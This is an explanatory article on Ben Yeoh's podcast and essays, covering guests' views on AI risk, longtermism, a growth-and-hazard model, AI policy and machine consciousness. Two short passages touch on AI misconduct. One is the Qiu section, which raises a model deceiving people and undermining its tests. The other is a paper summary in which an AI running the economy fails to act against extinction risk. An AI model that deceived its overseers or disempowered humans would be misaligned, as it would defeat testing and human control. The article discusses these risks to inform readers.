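# Ben Yeoh's podcast interviews and essays on AI risk and progress

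## Ben Yeoh and his podcast

Ben Yeoh is a healthcare investor, playwright and writer in London. He hosts *Ben Yeoh Chats*, a general-interest interview podcast, and publishes essays and notes on a website and in a newsletter, both called Then Do Better. The podcast began in April 2021 and had 93 episodes by October 2026. Most of them have little or nothing to do with artificial intelligence, but Yeoh has interviewed several people who build AI, work on AI policy or worry about its dangers. The subject has also come up with guests who were there to discuss obesity or war reporting. Yeoh has no professional role in AI research, but he has written about AI and the economy since 2025.

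### Career

Yeoh's main job is fund management. He writes in *Benjamin Yeoh / Ben Yeoh, CFA* that he started in investment in 2001 and moved to RBC Global Asset Management, the fund business of Royal Bank of Canada, in 2014. He is a senior portfolio manager there, specialising in healthcare companies. The firm also describes him as the global equity team's expert on ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing, and he co-wrote the CFA UK textbook on the subject. He is an associate fellow in the environment programme at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. According to Chatham House's *Benjamin Yeoh*, he chairs the Responsible Investment Advisory Committee for Royal London Asset Management and has served on advisory groups for the UK's Financial Reporting Council and the International Accounting Standards Board.

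Yeoh has worked in theatre for nearly as long. In *About*, he describes a "dual career" as playwright and investment analyst through most of his twenties; in his thirties he did less professional writing but sat on the boards of two theatre companies, Talawa and Coney. Camden People's Theatre's *Ben Yeoh* lists four stage plays: *Nakamitsu*, which won an award and ran at the Gate; *Yellow Gentlemen* at Oval House; *Lemon Love* at the Finborough; and *Lost in Peru* at Camden People's Theatre. He has also written for BBC Radio 4 and the World Service. With the Australian theatre-maker David Finnigan, later a podcast guest, he made and performed *Thinking Bigly*, a performance lecture (a talk staged as a show).

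Yeoh's website, Then Do Better, carries his investment writing, his arts writing and the podcast transcripts. His newsletter is just as varied. Of the ten issues he sent between late April and early September 2025, two have AI in the title, and one of those also covers feminism, poverty and Norwich. The other eight cover subjects such as tomato growing, cancer treatment, the Glastonbury festival and a coffin maker in Ghana.

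### The podcast

Pod Engine's directory page *Ben Yeoh Chats* dates the first episode to 11 April 2021 and the 93rd to 18 October 2026, and lists the podcast as monthly. The average over the whole run is closer to three episodes every two months, because Yeoh published faster at the beginning. From February 2023 to August 2025 he released about one a month. Those episodes average about an hour and a quarter; the shortest last 48 minutes and the longest, with the neuroscientist Patrick House, lasts an hour and 50 minutes. A 2022 conversation with the moral philosopher Larry Temkin took three hours, and Yeoh released it in two parts.

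Yeoh often begins an interview by asking what people most misunderstand about the guest's field, and he usually ends with the guest's current projects and some life advice. He writes notes for each episode and normally links to a transcript on Then Do Better, often with a captioned video. Some notes set out the guest's argument with long quotations, while others do little more than list the topics, without the guest's answers. The transcripts also need to be read with some care, because Then Do Better's *Alex Petropoulos*, the page for the October 2026 episode on Europe and AI, has a warning that the transcription is AI-assisted and may contain errors.

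Every listing of the show carries the disclaimer "Personal podcast, no organisational affiliation or endorsement." This matters because Yeoh manages pension money at a large firm. What he and his guests say about AI companies or AI policy is their own opinion, and neither RBC nor Chatham House endorses it.

Yeoh describes the show as featuring artists, philosophers, writers, theatre makers, activists and economists, and the episode list matches that description. Based on his *Ben Yeoh Chats* notes and the directory listings, 72 of the 93 episodes divide roughly as follows, each counted under one main subject. The other 21 are mostly from 2021, with a few from mid-2026.

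| Main subject | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, sustainability and green business | 11 | Chris Stark of the UK's Climate Change Committee (twice); the data scientist Hannah Ritchie (twice) |
| Economics, economic history and public policy | 10 | Mark Koyama on how the world became rich; Jennifer Doleac on reducing crime |
| Theatre, comedy, art and writing | 8 | Simon Kane on immersive theatre; Florence Evans on searching the Thames mud for old objects |
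| Philosophy | 7 | Larry Temkin; Ruth Chang on hard choices |
| Food, architecture and planning | 5 | Fuchsia Dunlop on Chinese cooking (twice) |
| Disability, autism and deafness | 4 | Dan Goodley on what disability shows about being human |
| Health and medicine | 4 | Clare Montagu on running a hospice during Covid |
| Education | 4 | Naomi Fisher on home education |
| AI, alone or as one of the headline subjects | 4 | Kanjun Qiu, head of an AI company; Alex Petropoulos |
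| Science and the mind | 3 | Michael Nielsen on how to improve science |
| Philanthropy | 2 | Nadia Asparouhova on the future of giving |
| Other | 10 | Policing, the priesthood, UFOs, war reporting |

Sorting the episodes takes some judgement. Yeoh's interview with the theatre-maker Sophie Woolley about going deaf and regaining her hearing could go under theatre or disability, and sustainability comes up in almost every episode. If anything, the AI row counts too many episodes. AI is clearly the main topic of two of its four, those with Qiu and Petropoulos. In the other two, with the policy researcher Julia Garayo Willemyns and the grant-maker Deena Mousa, it shares the title with economic growth and global health. Four in 72 is a little under 6 per cent. Even if AI were twice as common among the remaining 21 episodes, the whole run would contain only six or seven AI episodes.

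AI comes up much more often as a side topic. It appears in Yeoh's notes to twelve other episodes, bringing the total to 16 of 72. Yeoh opened his 2025 interview with the physicist Samir Varma by asking whether AI will gain consciousness, and he and the political philosopher Rebecca Lowe discussed ChatGPT as a philosopher. Daisy Christodoulou, who came to talk about football refereeing and schools, described using AI to assess pupils' work. These exchanges often take up only a few minutes of an hour-long conversation.

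There is very little evidence of how many people listen to the podcast. Pod Engine lists 28 ratings, 23 from Spotify and five from the American version of Apple Podcasts, but notes that ratings don't measure total listeners. Its automated analysis also wrongly says that the show does not typically feature guests, so its other inferences may be unreliable. The British Apple page had 11 ratings in early 2026. At about the same time, *Ben Yeoh Chats* had eight followers on Podbean, and nine subscribers and 224 plays on Castbox, another podcast app, but most people listen elsewhere. These numbers suggest a small audience, but there are no public download figures to show its size.

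### Overrated or underrated

Near the end of many interviews, Yeoh plays a game he borrowed from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who blogs at Marginal Revolution and hosts a podcast. Yeoh names something, and the guest says whether it is overrated or underrated, usually with a reason. The prompts are short and deliberately varied. For example, Yeoh asked Asparouhova to rate effective altruism, Miami, crowdfunding, Toulouse, newsletters and the singer Katy Perry.

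Through this game, AI came up in interviews on other subjects at a time when few of Yeoh's guests worked on it. In early 2022 he asked two guests in succession about "rogue AI", meaning an AI system that acts outside human control. He asked Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, about it between cryptocurrency and animal welfare. He asked Stephan Guyenet, a neuroscientist who studies obesity, about it along with climate change and nuclear war. Listeners who wanted to hear Guyenet on appetite and weight-loss drugs therefore also heard his quick opinion on AI risk, which is outside his field.

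An answer in the game compares the credit or attention a thing gets with what it deserves, so it depends on how much attention the guest thinks the thing already gets. Such an answer is easy to misread as a forecast. A guest might think an AI catastrophe very unlikely and still call it underrated because they think hardly anyone is working to prevent it. The format also leaves little room for argument.

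AI was not one of Yeoh's favourite subjects for the game either. His notes list a carbon tax in at least ten episodes, universal basic income in six and rogue AI in two. When he played it with Qiu, who runs an AI company, he asked her about city planning, high-frequency trading and diversity, among other things, and kept the AI questions for the main conversation.

### Effective altruism, progress studies and Emergent Ventures

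Much of the podcast's discussion of AI comes out of two overlapping intellectual movements, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism, or EA, uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Many of its members are drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care enormously about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, because such a catastrophe would also prevent all the future lives that could have followed.

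Yeoh asked David Edmonds, the biographer of the philosopher Derek Parfit, whether he would kill five people today or five people in a hundred years. Edmonds agreed with Parfit's moral premise that a life in the future is worth as much as a life now, but he narrowly chose the later deaths because killing people today also affects who gets born. In the three-hour interview, Temkin worried that people could focus too much on the long term. As a pluralist, he thinks that fairness, justice, health and other values all count, and that following only one of them can lead people astray.

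Progress studies is research and advocacy on what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. Its supporters tend to see slow growth and obstructive institutions as serious problems in themselves, whereas a longtermist may first ask whether a new technology is safe. The two movements overlap. Stapp's think tank aims to accelerate progress "while safeguarding humanity's future", and he told Yeoh that he borrowed a test from effective altruism to choose its subjects: whether the work would have an impact, whether the problem is tractable, and whether few others are studying it.

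Yeoh is close to both movements but keeps some distance from EA. He wrote in *Microgrant*, a November 2022 post on EA's online forum, that he did not identify as an effective altruist in particular and was probably more pluralist than the typical one. The post advertised grants of up to £1,000, which he pays for out of his earnings, for people trying to make a positive difference in almost any field, including the arts.

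He compared those grants to Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme for people with ambitious ideas. Cowen has run it since 2018 from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In the university's *Cowen named inaugural TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2025), the head of the economics department describes an approach of "rapid decisions and taking an occasional risk" that funds established scholars and sometimes people still in high school. Cowen, answering a questionnaire for funders, wrote that a project "can be anything" that changes the world for the better. He relies on applications and word of mouth, and does not advertise, to avoid a flood of requests. According to EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*, Cowen announced a special round of grants in April 2022 to find talented AI researchers in emerging economies.

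Yeoh noticed the programme early. In a December 2018 post on Then Do Better, more than two years before the podcast started, he urged readers to apply and wrote that the investment would be "heavy on the person".

He has also helped to bring these circles together in person, at meetings he calls UnConferences. Anyone in the room can propose a session for the timetable, which conference organisers would ordinarily fix in advance, and people then join whichever small group interests them. Yeoh learned the method, called Open Space, through Improbable, a theatre company of which he is a trustee. His *Invite* (2022) gives two reasons for using it: the best conversations at conferences tend to happen in the corridors, and the audience has as many ideas as the panel. The event it announced, on sustainability and longtermism, took place at Chatham House in September 2022, and the suggested topics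 included the risks and opportunities of AI.

In July 2023 Yeoh wrote up a Progress Summit that included an UnConference session. By Yeoh's account, Cowen told the meeting that a long period of stagnation might be ending, and named biomedicine, computing power (with AI as the example) and green energy as promising areas. Yeoh recorded 18 proposed sessions, on subjects such as state capacity, meritocracy, the care of babies and whether Britain should be more religious. None of the titles mentions AI, but he discussed AI resilience with people between sessions. In 2025 his newsletter included notes from an unofficial London UnConference for the Emergent Ventures circle.

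How much Yeoh's choice of guests depends on this network is partly guesswork, but the guest list and the network clearly overlap. Stapp had Cowen's backing for his think tank, Asparouhova is an Emergent Ventures fellow, and Saloni Dattani and Samuel Hughes both edit *Works in Progress*, a magazine about progress. In the 2022 invitation to forum readers, Yeoh described Stapp and Leopold Aschenbrenner as guests aligned with effective altruism and Temkin as a critic. He placed Asparouhova and the independent researcher Aella near the movement, and listed Matt Clancy, Anton Howes and Stian Westlake as thinkers on innovation and progress. He put those names first because he was trying to attract effective altruists to an event. The full episode list has at least as many people from other parts of his life, including Finnigan, old friends from the theatre and a former stockbroker who used to pitch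 him shares.

Even so, most of the early discussion of AI came through people Yeoh knew in EA and progress circles. It began in 2021 with Aschenbrenner, who was then thinking about economic growth and existential risk.

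## 2021 and 2022: existential risk, economic growth and "rogue AI"

Leopold Aschenbrenner was the guest on the podcast's eighth episode, which Yeoh released on 23 June 2021. He had entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated in 2021 as valedictorian. He held an Emergent Ventures grant, worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and had drafted a paper on how economic growth affects the chance of an existential catastrophe. The conversation ran for an hour and 48 minutes, and much of it was about German universities, Rubik's cubes and the merits of going to college early. Yeoh's episode notes and a short summary on Aschenbrenner's site include several of his conclusions but few of his reasons.

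Leopold Aschenbrenner and Yeoh spent about a minute and a half on AI risk and twelve minutes on falling birth rates, according to the timings in Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk, German Culture, Valedictorian efficiency* (2021). In *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, Aschenbrenner summed up one of his points as "AI might be less transformative than some think". Neither that summary nor the podcast notes include his estimate of how dangerous AI might be. He thought climate change was somewhat overrated, and the notes describe it as a real risk but not a top existential one. They list nuclear weapons and falling fertility as underrated risks. He also worried about a long stagnation like the Dark Ages.

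For part of the interview, Yeoh added an imaginary third speaker, "phantom Tyler Cowen", and guessed what Cowen might say. He also included the phantom in the overrated/underrated game, which took up almost 19 minutes. Aschenbrenner was a good person to try this on because he knew the real Cowen through his grant.

The first disagreement with Cowen in Aschenbrenner's summary was about "the lifespan of civilization". The two time frames in the notes are 700 years and millions of years. Neither is attributed, but the shorter one is presumably Cowen's, since Aschenbrenner worked on the very long term.

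The length of humanity's future changes how growth compares with safety. Suppose one policy makes everyone rich ten years sooner, and another raises humanity's chance of living out its full span by one percentage point. If that span is 700 years, the safety policy adds seven years on average, and the two policies are about equally good. If it is a million years, the safety policy adds 10,000 years on average, while the growth policy still brings wealth forward by only ten. Someone who expects millions of years will therefore care about growth mainly for its effect on survival, the subject of Aschenbrenner's paper.

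### How growth could raise or lower the risk

The paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, dates from 2020. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later paper about advanced AI, growth and human survival, gives Aschenbrenner's equation, which in slightly simpler notation is:

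m = m₀ × Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ

Here m is the hazard rate, C is consumption, and H is the quantity of safety goods, meaning whatever a society produces to prevent catastrophe. The constant m₀ sets the general level of danger. The exponent ε (epsilon) determines how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β (beta) determines how strongly safety goods lower it. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption doubles the hazard and doubling safety goods halves it.

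Growth can therefore raise or lower the hazard. The hazard falls when β times the growth rate of safety goods exceeds ε times the growth rate of consumption. If both exponents are 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, safety goods have to grow by more than 2%. If ε is 2 and β is 1, they have to grow by more than 4%, so society must keep moving resources from consumption to safety.

A society might be willing to give up more consumption for safety as it gets richer, because each extra pound of consumption adds less to a comfortable life than to a poor one, while a comfortable life is worth more to the person living it. The hazard could therefore rise while a society is poor and spends little on safety, then fall once it is rich enough to spend a lot. But rich countries might still spend too little, because each would like the others to pay for preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

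The chance of a long future depends on the sum of the hazards in every year. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% and halves smoothly every century, the yearly hazards add up to only about 0.144 over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^−0.144, or about 87%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real hazard. The same arithmetic helps explain the argument about 700 years. An average survival time of 700 years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.14% a year, so anyone who expects millions of years must believe that the hazard will fall very far.

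Faster growth lowers the total risk if the danger depends on a society's stage of development and a safer stage lies ahead. At a risk of 0.5% a year, a society has a 61% chance of surviving a dangerous stage that lasts a century. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the chance is 78%. Stagnation is the worst case, because a society could be stuck at the dangerous stage indefinitely. This may be why Aschenbrenner spent so long on birth rates, since fewer people means fewer researchers and probably slower growth.

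Faster growth doesn't reduce the risk if the danger comes from each new invention rather than from the time spent living with it. A society that makes ten dangerous inventions in 50 years instead of 100 still faces all ten, and has less time to prepare for each. Growth also raises the total risk if safety never catches up with consumption, for example because ε is large and safety spending does little.

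Aschenbrenner later revised the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. As *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the 2025 version, the two replaced safety goods with a direct choice about how much output to give up. If x is the share of output that people consume, and society uses the rest to reduce existential risk, the equation becomes:

m = m₀ × Cᵋ × xᵝ

Policymakers can now choose to make sacrifices for safety, and the hazard falls only if x shrinks fast enough to outweigh the growth of C. Both equations are assumptions about how the world works. There have been no existential catastrophes from which to estimate ε or β.

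Both also apply to an economy that humans run. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what would happen if AI ran it. The paper predicts that such an AI would take the risk of extinction into account, but describes a way this could fail. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption is dangerous, it may underestimate the danger and not act. Humans might then go extinct, or gradually lose their power over the economy and their own future. Aschenbrenner's argument that rich societies spend more on safety would not help much then, because people would no longer decide what to spend.

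### Larry Temkin's objections

A longtermist who accepts the 87% figure above will usually want to raise it, even if this leaves people alive now somewhat worse off. Larry Temkin doubts that we should settle the matter by arithmetic. When he spoke to Yeoh in July 2022, he was about to retire from Rutgers University. He knew longtermism at first hand, since Derek Parfit had been his mentor and he had supervised Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. He told Yeoh that the thesis was brilliant and had been hugely influential among effective altruists.

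In the transcript on Then Do Better, Temkin begins by agreeing with much of the longtermist case. For most of history, he says, people thought an act was wrong only if it left somebody worse off. This rule fails for future generations because our choices affect who is born. Suppose one policy leads to future people with decent lives and another leads to different people with much better lives. If we choose the first, nobody is worse off, since the people who exist would otherwise never have lived. Temkin credits Parfit with showing that people had overlooked this problem, and thinks we have a moral duty to consider the future.

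Temkin rejects relying on expected utility theory alone to make the decision. Applying the theory means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and picking the option with the highest total. In his book *Being Good in a World of Need*, he tests the theory with a made-up choice between two projects.

- Poverty Elimination would certainly give 100 million people 75 good years each instead of 15 miserable ones. Temkin scores this at 825 billion units, where a unit is a year of life multiplied by a number for its quality.
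- Asteroid Deflector has a one in a thousand chance of working, against an asteroid that has a one in 250,000 chance of destroying all life in the next 200 years. It improves the odds of survival by four in a billion.

Temkin supposes that humanity, if it survives, will probably have at least 100 billion people alive at a time for 500 million years. Four billionths of a future that large is worth 36,000 billion units, so the asteroid project, though it looks hopeless, is worth over 43 times as much as ending the poverty. He then adds a backup machine, worth 1,800 billion units, for a part with a 5% chance of failing, and a second backup, worth 900 billion, in case the first one fails. Under the theory, the money should go to the machine every time and never to the poor, but Temkin would help the poor.

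Beckstead had told Temkin that real effective altruists would not fund an asteroid deflector, and that work on nuclear weapons policy, AI and threats to liberal democracy might do thousands or millions of times more good. Temkin agrees that existential risks deserve significant resources, but he objects that once all the better projects are funded, the theory still ranks funding the deflector above helping the poor.

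This is a good objection to the most extreme form of longtermism, but it has less force against work on a danger that is fairly likely and fairly close. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone this century, people alive today would have plenty of reason to prevent it, even without counting future lives. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Temkin cites, argues along these lines that careful work on global catastrophes is more cost-effective than a leading malaria charity, even if one counts only deaths in the next 100 years. The argument then depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the work would make it less likely.

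Temkin raised two other objections with Yeoh. If only the total amount of happiness matters, he said, it would be much cheaper to breed cockroaches that feel pleasure and send them into space than to send humans. People who find that absurd must value something besides happiness, such as art or achievement, and perhaps no quantity of small pleasures is worth as much as a great play. He also suspects that the universe contains many other beings with good lives, so human extinction would be a smaller loss than longtermists think. The second objection is weaker, because nobody has found life elsewhere, and if humans might be alone, the stakes could be as high as longtermists fear.

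He described effective altruists as "on the side of the angels". Yeoh asked whether people could at least agree on effective altruism as a simpler project to improve human welfare. Temkin, a pluralist, replied that how much good an act does is always relevant but never the only factor. Three years later, in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, Yeoh (2025) used the work of Temkin and Ruth Chang, another of his guests, to question whether anyone can rank all possible futures on a single scale of welfare.

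### Three guests on AI risk

Between his interviews with Aschenbrenner and Temkin, Yeoh asked three guests about existential risk or rogue AI. None of them worked on AI, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

David Spiegelhalter, a statistician and former president of the Royal Statistical Society, appeared on the podcast in December 2021 to talk about Covid numbers. Yeoh asked whether we should spend more or less time on existential risks, given that people agree they are small but disagree on the figures. Spiegelhalter, who had once sat on the advisory board of a Cambridge centre that studies these risks, was glad somebody did this work but warned that it is easy to imagine horrible things and make too much of them. By definition these events have never happened, so statistical models are of limited use and people must also rely on judgement. He thought "a lot of the claims about AI are a bit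 overblown". The episode notes, in Yeoh's *David Spiegelhalter* (2022), describe AI a little differently, as "an extreme existential risk but perhaps over rated".

Spiegelhalter gave no specific reason for doubting the claims about AI, and Yeoh moved on to drug regulation. Just before, though, Spiegelhalter had described getting a similar judgement wrong. Years earlier, when he heard people worry about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or dangerous in order to study them, he thought scientists could control it. By 2021 he considered a laboratory leak a plausible origin of Covid, though he didn't say it had happened, and he admitted "I was wrong". He also told Yeoh that Britain's official list of national risks had treated an emerging virus as a much smaller threat than pandemic flu. These examples are a reason not to put much weight on an expert's first impression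 of a danger outside his field, though they don't show that Spiegelhalter was wrong about AI.

Alec Stapp gave a fuller answer in early 2022. In Then Do Better's *Alec Stapp*, he called rogue AI overrated, "just because I don't fully understand it", and said he was still reading about it. He was not convinced by the calculations that led people worried about AI to conclude that almost nothing else was worth working on. Because he was uncertain which moral view is right, he wanted some people to work on AI and others on pandemics or global health. He also doubted that the danger was likely enough, or that anyone had a workable solution that wouldn't make things worse. If he had thought otherwise, he said, his think tank would have had full-time staff working on it.

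Earlier in the interview he had explained that his organisation tries to get policies through Washington, but the people who worked on AI risk could not tell him which policies to ask for. Some were reluctant to discuss the subject in public in case the information did harm. Researchers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, did not agree enough on a solution for him to help, so he was "watching and waiting". He thought nuclear security was very important, but he held back from that too because he and his co-founder had no strategy for reducing the risk. His "overrated" was therefore largely a judgement about what a small think tank could usefully do in 2022, and it could change as soon as somebody came up with a good policy.

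Stephan Guyenet's view is unknown, because Then Do Better's *Stephan Guyenet on diet, obesity models, and obesity drugs* records the question but not his answer. He had probably come across the argument about AI, since he had worked on projects for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two organisations close to effective altruism.

### What Aschenbrenner did next

Of these guests, Aschenbrenner later became by far the most involved in AI. He did not become an academic economist, partly because of Cowen. Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (June 2024) quoted him recalling that Cowen had called him one of the best young economists he had met, then told him he should probably not go to graduate school. Aschenbrenner went to work at OpenAI instead, and after leaving he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. It argued that artificial general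 intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) was plausible by 2027, and that American laboratories were far too easy to spy on.

By 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner had clearly changed his mind about how transformative AI might be. In 2021 he and Yeoh had spent a minute and a half on AI risk. In 2024 he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for about four and a half hours, mostly about AI, including a quarter of an hour on alignment and a section on the investment fund he was starting. Some people who worry about AI thought he was still not worried enough. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called him "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic" about alignment and existential risk, and feared that this could lead him to support policies that make the danger worse.

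## Late 2022 to January 2026: guests on building, governing and using AI

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Yeoh interviewed Kanjun Qiu, who was trying to build AI herself. In *Kanjun Qiu*, Yeoh (2023) introduces her as co-founder and chief executive of Generally Intelligent, an AI research company. They talked for nearly two hours about AI, therapy, dinosaurs and ballroom dancing.

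### Building agents and understanding them

Generally Intelligent worked on general-purpose agents, AI systems that can carry out many kinds of task instead of only answering questions. Qiu hoped for a theory that could predict how an agent would behave before anyone built it, based on the training data, the type of model and the training procedure. She compared AI with bridges and nuclear power plants, which are dangerous in principle but which engineers have made safe by understanding how they work.

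Yeoh asked Qiu how worried she was about rogue AI. She said the risk was that nobody knew how the models would develop. Neural networks are complex systems and can behave in ways that nobody designed, so she couldn't rule out that one would try to deceive people. Unlike Spiegelhalter a year earlier, she didn't call the fears overblown, but she gave no probability either.

The comparison with bridges is weak in one respect: unlike a bridge, an AI system might learn to deceive people. That possibility makes good test results less reassuring, so engineers need to know what is going on inside the system before it becomes powerful. But Qiu's company was working on the agents and the theory at the same time.

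The company now calls itself Imbue. According to Metacast's *Developing AI Agents with Generally Intelligent* (2023), it had raised $20 million by August 2023 and had made its research environment open source. It still produces a podcast, *Generally Intelligent*, in which Qiu features two of the 14 researchers who wrote a paper arguing that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call the new field "learning mechanics". According to the episode notes, people still largely don't know why deep learning works, so the theory Qiu wanted is still at an early stage.

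Her other interest was metascience, the study of how science is organised and how it could work better. She had just written a long essay on it with the physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Yeoh's guests. They were puzzled that new funders set out to support risky research but end up paying for the same safe projects as everyone else. Among other ideas, they suggested funding only proposals that reviewers strongly disagree about.

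Qiu used the example of randomised trials to connect this with AI. She said physicists rarely need such trials because they can explain why things happen, while researchers use them on people and institutions because those are too complicated to explain. She thought AI might change that, because a chatbot that talked to everyone in an institution would build up a model of how the institution worked, which researchers could then inspect. She also thought AI could improve democracy, since a vote collects very little information from each person and an AI system could take in much more.

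Yeoh had already suggested that what an institution knows is closer to art than to physics, because its value depends on the time and the people, so even a good trial could mislead later. What the chatbot learned could mislead in the same way, especially if staff behaved differently once they knew it was learning from them. Anyone able to inspect it would also learn a lot about those staff. Researchers would still have to understand the chatbot, which is the problem Qiu's company was trying to solve.

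Near the end, Qiu asked Yeoh why people in Silicon Valley undervalue art. He blamed their reliance on expected value, and gave the example of a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so someone maximising expected value would keep playing. After ten rounds the expected value is up by about 22%, but the chance that the world still exists is about one in 840. Qiu said she used to think people could fix such problems by adding whatever was missing to the calculation, but now suspected that some things couldn't be measured, perhaps for a very long time. This makes her own work harder, because an important part of AI safety, she had told Yeoh, is deciding which values to give the machines.

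Yeoh said that people in 1850 would be amazed at how rich the world has become, and just as amazed at how badly that wealth is shared. Qiu thought that AI, which was improving much faster than most people realised, would make this matter even more, and that capitalism might need some addition to cope.

### AI in Britain's economic policy

Julia Garayo Willemyns was co-director of UK Day One, a think tank that began as a project for the 2024 election year and promotes economic growth. In October 2024 she told Yeoh that Britain wasn't taking AI seriously enough. She said people in government were mostly interested in using it to improve public services, while the wider discussion was about ethics or existential risk. She wanted this work to continue, but with more attention to the economy and national security. Britain earns most of its money from services, and she expected AI to automate many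 service jobs. She also thought the country should have some computing power and talent of its own, for the same reason that it needs some of its own energy.

Yeoh asked whether this called for a new institution, and invited her to pitch for anything from £50 million to £5 billion. She preferred to use the existing science department and AI Safety Institute, with investment led from Downing Street. In the transcript on Then Do Better, she makes four main proposals:

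- The government should build supercomputers for academics and start-ups.
- A national data library should clean up public data and give British researchers access. Large AI companies could pay for it, perhaps with a small share of their equity.
- Private companies should find it easier to build data centres.
- An "office for talent" should look for exceptional young people, for example at maths and physics Olympiads, and bring them to British universities on fellowships like the Rhodes.

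Much of this soon became government policy. In January 2025 ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and backed its recommendations. They promised to increase public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI Growth Zones" where companies could build data centres more easily. They also confirmed the National Data Library, already in Labour's 2024 manifesto. The plan called for a scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes and a team to recruit leading AI researchers, which together closely resemble the talent office. Many people were asking for the same things, so it is hard to tell how much difference UK Day One made.

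Yeoh asked Garayo Willemyns how she balanced the risks of AI against the benefits of going faster. She was "to some extent convinced" by the arguments for slowing down, so she favoured policies that would still do good if AI, like nuclear fusion, always remained 20 years away. For example, a supercomputer is useful for other research, and a talented migrant can do good work in any field. Yeoh leaned towards going faster, and supposed for the sake of argument that AI could raise the chance of reaching net zero emissions from 30% to 50%.

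Her test is good if the worry is that AI will disappoint, but it doesn't cover the possibility that AI is dangerous. In that case, more computing power and talent could bring the danger closer. An academic supercomputer in Britain would probably make little difference to the worldwide race, but a successful campaign to attract the best AI researchers might.

Her solutions also fall short of the problem she described. If AI automates much of the service sector, fellowships for Olympiad winners won't do much for the people who lose their jobs. When Yeoh raised inequality, she said she was confident about how to help people with exceptional potential, but not about how to help less productive people. She thought universal basic income was probably overrated and was more interested in a tax system that pays people on low incomes.

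### Whether AI could be conscious

In early 2025 two guests considered AI more philosophically. Rebecca Lowe, in the February transcript on Then Do Better, called ChatGPT an increasingly good philosopher, at least for users willing to put in some work. She had once bullied it to find out whether it was a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results, and "felt morally dirty afterwards". She doubted that a chatbot has moral status, which would mean that a person could wrong it. She was polite to it because she thought it good to practise being a good person. Yeoh says please and thank you too, partly because he thinks he gets better answers.

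Lowe also argued that a video game about abusing women would be disrespectful to women, even though no real woman is involved. By the same reasoning, bullying a machine that talks like a person might be disrespectful to people. Neither argument requires the machine to feel anything. Yeoh then asked about artificial wombs and mentioned AI soldiers. Lowe discussed only the wombs, but her main point applies more widely. She argued that people should settle the ethics before a technology arrives, because once they are using it they tend to find reasons to continue.

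In *Samir Varma* (Then Do Better, April 2025), Yeoh asks Varma, a physicist and investor who has written a book on free will, whether AI will gain consciousness. Varma replies "yes, definitely", though he doesn't know when. He sees no reason why a computer couldn't be conscious, since people and computers are both made of atoms that obey the same laws.

Varma bases his view of free will on the same laws. He thinks they are deterministic, so the present state of the world fixes everything that happens later, and people have no free will "in theory". But nobody can work out what they will do until they have done it, and he calls this free will "in practice". He gives three reasons why prediction fails.

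- There is too much to calculate. A human body contains about 10²⁷ atoms. To predict one second of someone's life, you would also need to know about every particle within 300,000 kilometres, because light from that far away could arrive in time to make a difference.
- Many systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow. If an error doubles at every step, a mistake in the 70th decimal place becomes as large as the number itself after about 233 steps. More accurate measurement only delays the problem.
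- Some processes have no shortcut, even when the rules are simple. The only way to learn the result is to go through every step. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Varma considers it his strongest argument.

Quantum mechanics is the obvious difficulty for a determinist, because it usually gives only the probability of each result. Varma replies that a measurement just joins the observer and the object into one larger system, which also follows fixed laws. Physicists disagree about this, and he is too quick to dismiss the other interpretations. His second reply, which is better, is that even if the results are random, nobody controls the probabilities, so randomness alone can't make a choice free. In Brain Inspired's *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell*, Mitchell discusses how the brain can harness randomness when needed.

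Unpredictability is a poor basis for free will, however. The weather is chaotic, but nobody thinks a storm chooses its path. And you can refuse a bribe freely even if your friends were certain you would. In principle, anyone with a chatbot's program can run a copy with the same input and the same random numbers, and see the answer before the original produces it. If being unpredictable gave the original free will, running the copy first would take that freedom away without changing anything about the original. Computational irreducibility doesn't prevent this, because the copy still goes through every step, just sooner.

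Varma explains well why people feel free. We have to think before we act because we don't yet know what we will decide. The hosts of StarTalk's *Do We Have Free Will?* ask Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist who denies free will, whether feeling that we have it is enough. Most people want more, such as acting for their own reasons or being able to change their minds when they hear a good argument. An AI system might be able to do those things, but its unpredictability isn't evidence that it can.

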